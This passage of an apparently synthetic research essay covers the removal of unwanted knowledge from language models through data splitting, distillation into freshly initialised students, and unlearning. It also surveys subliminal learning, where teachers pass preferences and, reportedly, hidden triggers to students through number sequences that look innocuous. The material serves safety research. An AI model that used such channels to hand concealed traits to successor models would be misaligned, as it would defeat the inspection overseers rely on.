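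So the separation kept some of the benefit of the restricted images, but the model still drew some of the restricted subjects. These rates measure what the model draws, not how quickly it would relearn the rest. Suppression was less effective when Rajan and colleagues instead isolated the restricted subjects in a separate module without splitting the captions. To split scientific text in the same way, someone would have to decide which half of the sentence about the melting sample is about people.

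### Training a fresh network on clean output

A developer who already has a tagged network can try the remedy suggested earlier for leaked weights, which is to train a second network from random weights, using only text that the first writes under the clean tag. This is a form of distillation, in which one network, the student, learns to imitate another, the teacher.

The information argument also applies to the student. The student's weights depend only on the teacher's text, T, and on fresh random choices, so they carry at most I(F; T) bits about the flagged text, F. If the teacher were ideal, T would be a sample from the clean distribution, and selecting an author and then training the student only on that author's text would amount to removing the other authors.

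The best evidence that starting from random weights matters comes from Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained one network of 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean, and another on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual network to match the English network's predictions on both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. When they retrained both on Korean, the formerly bilingual network learned it much faster. A third network, which started from random weights and was trained to imitate the same English network, learned Korean about as slowly as the English network did.

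Two networks in this experiment had nearly the same outputs, even on Korean text, but very different amounts of Korean left in their weights. The pattern was the same for sums and products. If an ability can remain in a network whose outputs on the flagged material match those of a network without it, then generating text under a clean tag cannot remove the ability, because it doesn't change the weights.

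In practice, nobody would have the English-only network to copy. Lee and colleagues therefore suppressed Korean in the bilingual network with three existing unlearning methods and distilled each result into a fresh student. The students relearned Korean much more slowly than their teachers, in some cases about as slowly as a network trained on filtered data. Results were worse when the teacher's suppression was poor. In an arithmetic test, one method left the teacher with 6.8 percent accuracy on multiplication and division and only 62 percent on the addition and subtraction it was supposed to keep. Its student was less resistant to relearning than the others.

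This is close to distilling from a clean tag but doesn't test it. Their teachers had gone through unlearning, while a tagged teacher still has the unwanted knowledge and the clean tag just doesn't select it. Their students also learned from the teacher's full probabilities for each next token, on training text that included the unwanted material, whereas a clean-tag student would see only finished text. The retraining attacks were also short compared with those in *Deep Ignorance*.

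Lee and colleagues found a method that takes less compute than a full second training run by starting the student from a damaged copy of the teacher. They shrink the teacher's weights and add random noise, then repair the damage by distillation. More damage makes the student more resistant to relearning but takes more compute to repair. At its strongest setting, the method matched filtering with 60 to 80 percent of the compute of training from scratch. When they tried it on a ready-made model with two billion parameters, general knowledge scores fell by about 5 percent, which they attribute to distilling on too little text. In a human-blind design, starting from a damaged copy also means the information bound no longer holds, because the student's starting weights still depend on the flagged text.

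### What the teacher's text can carry

The remaining doubt is about I(F; T). A teacher model's text can carry traces of the teacher's other knowledge that no reader would notice. In the best-known demonstration, summarised in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a student on the numbers, and the student sometimes began to name cats as its favourite animal. This effect is called subliminal learning. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), other researchers have also transferred abilities and hidden triggers this way.

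Whether this threatens a fresh student depends on how much the student must share with the teacher for a preference to transfer. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that both must start from the same random weights, because the link between a preference and a slight shift in the numbers arises by chance from those weights. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with different starting weights. If different starting weights always prevented transfer, a developer would only have to draw new random weights for the student.

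Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested many more pairs of small models in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* and did find transfer between unrelated ones. They gave teacher models a preference for an animal, trained students on numbers the teachers generated, and compared them with control students trained on numbers from a model without the preference. The table shows how many students ended up more likely than every control to name the animal, and the typical gain among those students.

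| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain of those students, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different size | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

With different starting weights, most students showed no clear effect and the typical gain was tiny, but the largest gain was 61 points. Part of the signal was how often each number appeared. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that occurred at the same frequencies, Pythia students still acquired 40 to 92 percent of the preference. That part of the signal doesn't depend on a hidden match between two networks, so we can't expect new starting weights to block it.

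These results probably overstate the leak from a clean tag, because the teachers were expressing the preference while they wrote, and a tagged teacher would be writing as somebody else. The results may not apply at all to a student trained from scratch. The students here had already learned the concept of a cat in pretraining, whereas a new student would have to build its concept of a person from whatever the text carries. Nobody in this work trained a student from scratch on a tagged teacher's output.

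Tang and colleagues found that preferences passed from teacher to student more consistently, and with less training, when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities than from its text. This suggests that a developer who wants to remove the flagged author should give the student only finished text and new starting weights, and accept slower learning.

No choice of settings lets the student learn from the human-tagged text without raising the bound. A developer might prefer distillation to filtering because the teacher has learned useful things from that text, perhaps some physics that appears only in letters. If the student learns that physics, information about the letters has reached it through T, and the bound has risen by at least as much. The developer can inspect the teacher's text and discard passages that reveal too much about people, but this is also filtering, applied to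 a corpus that the teacher wrote.
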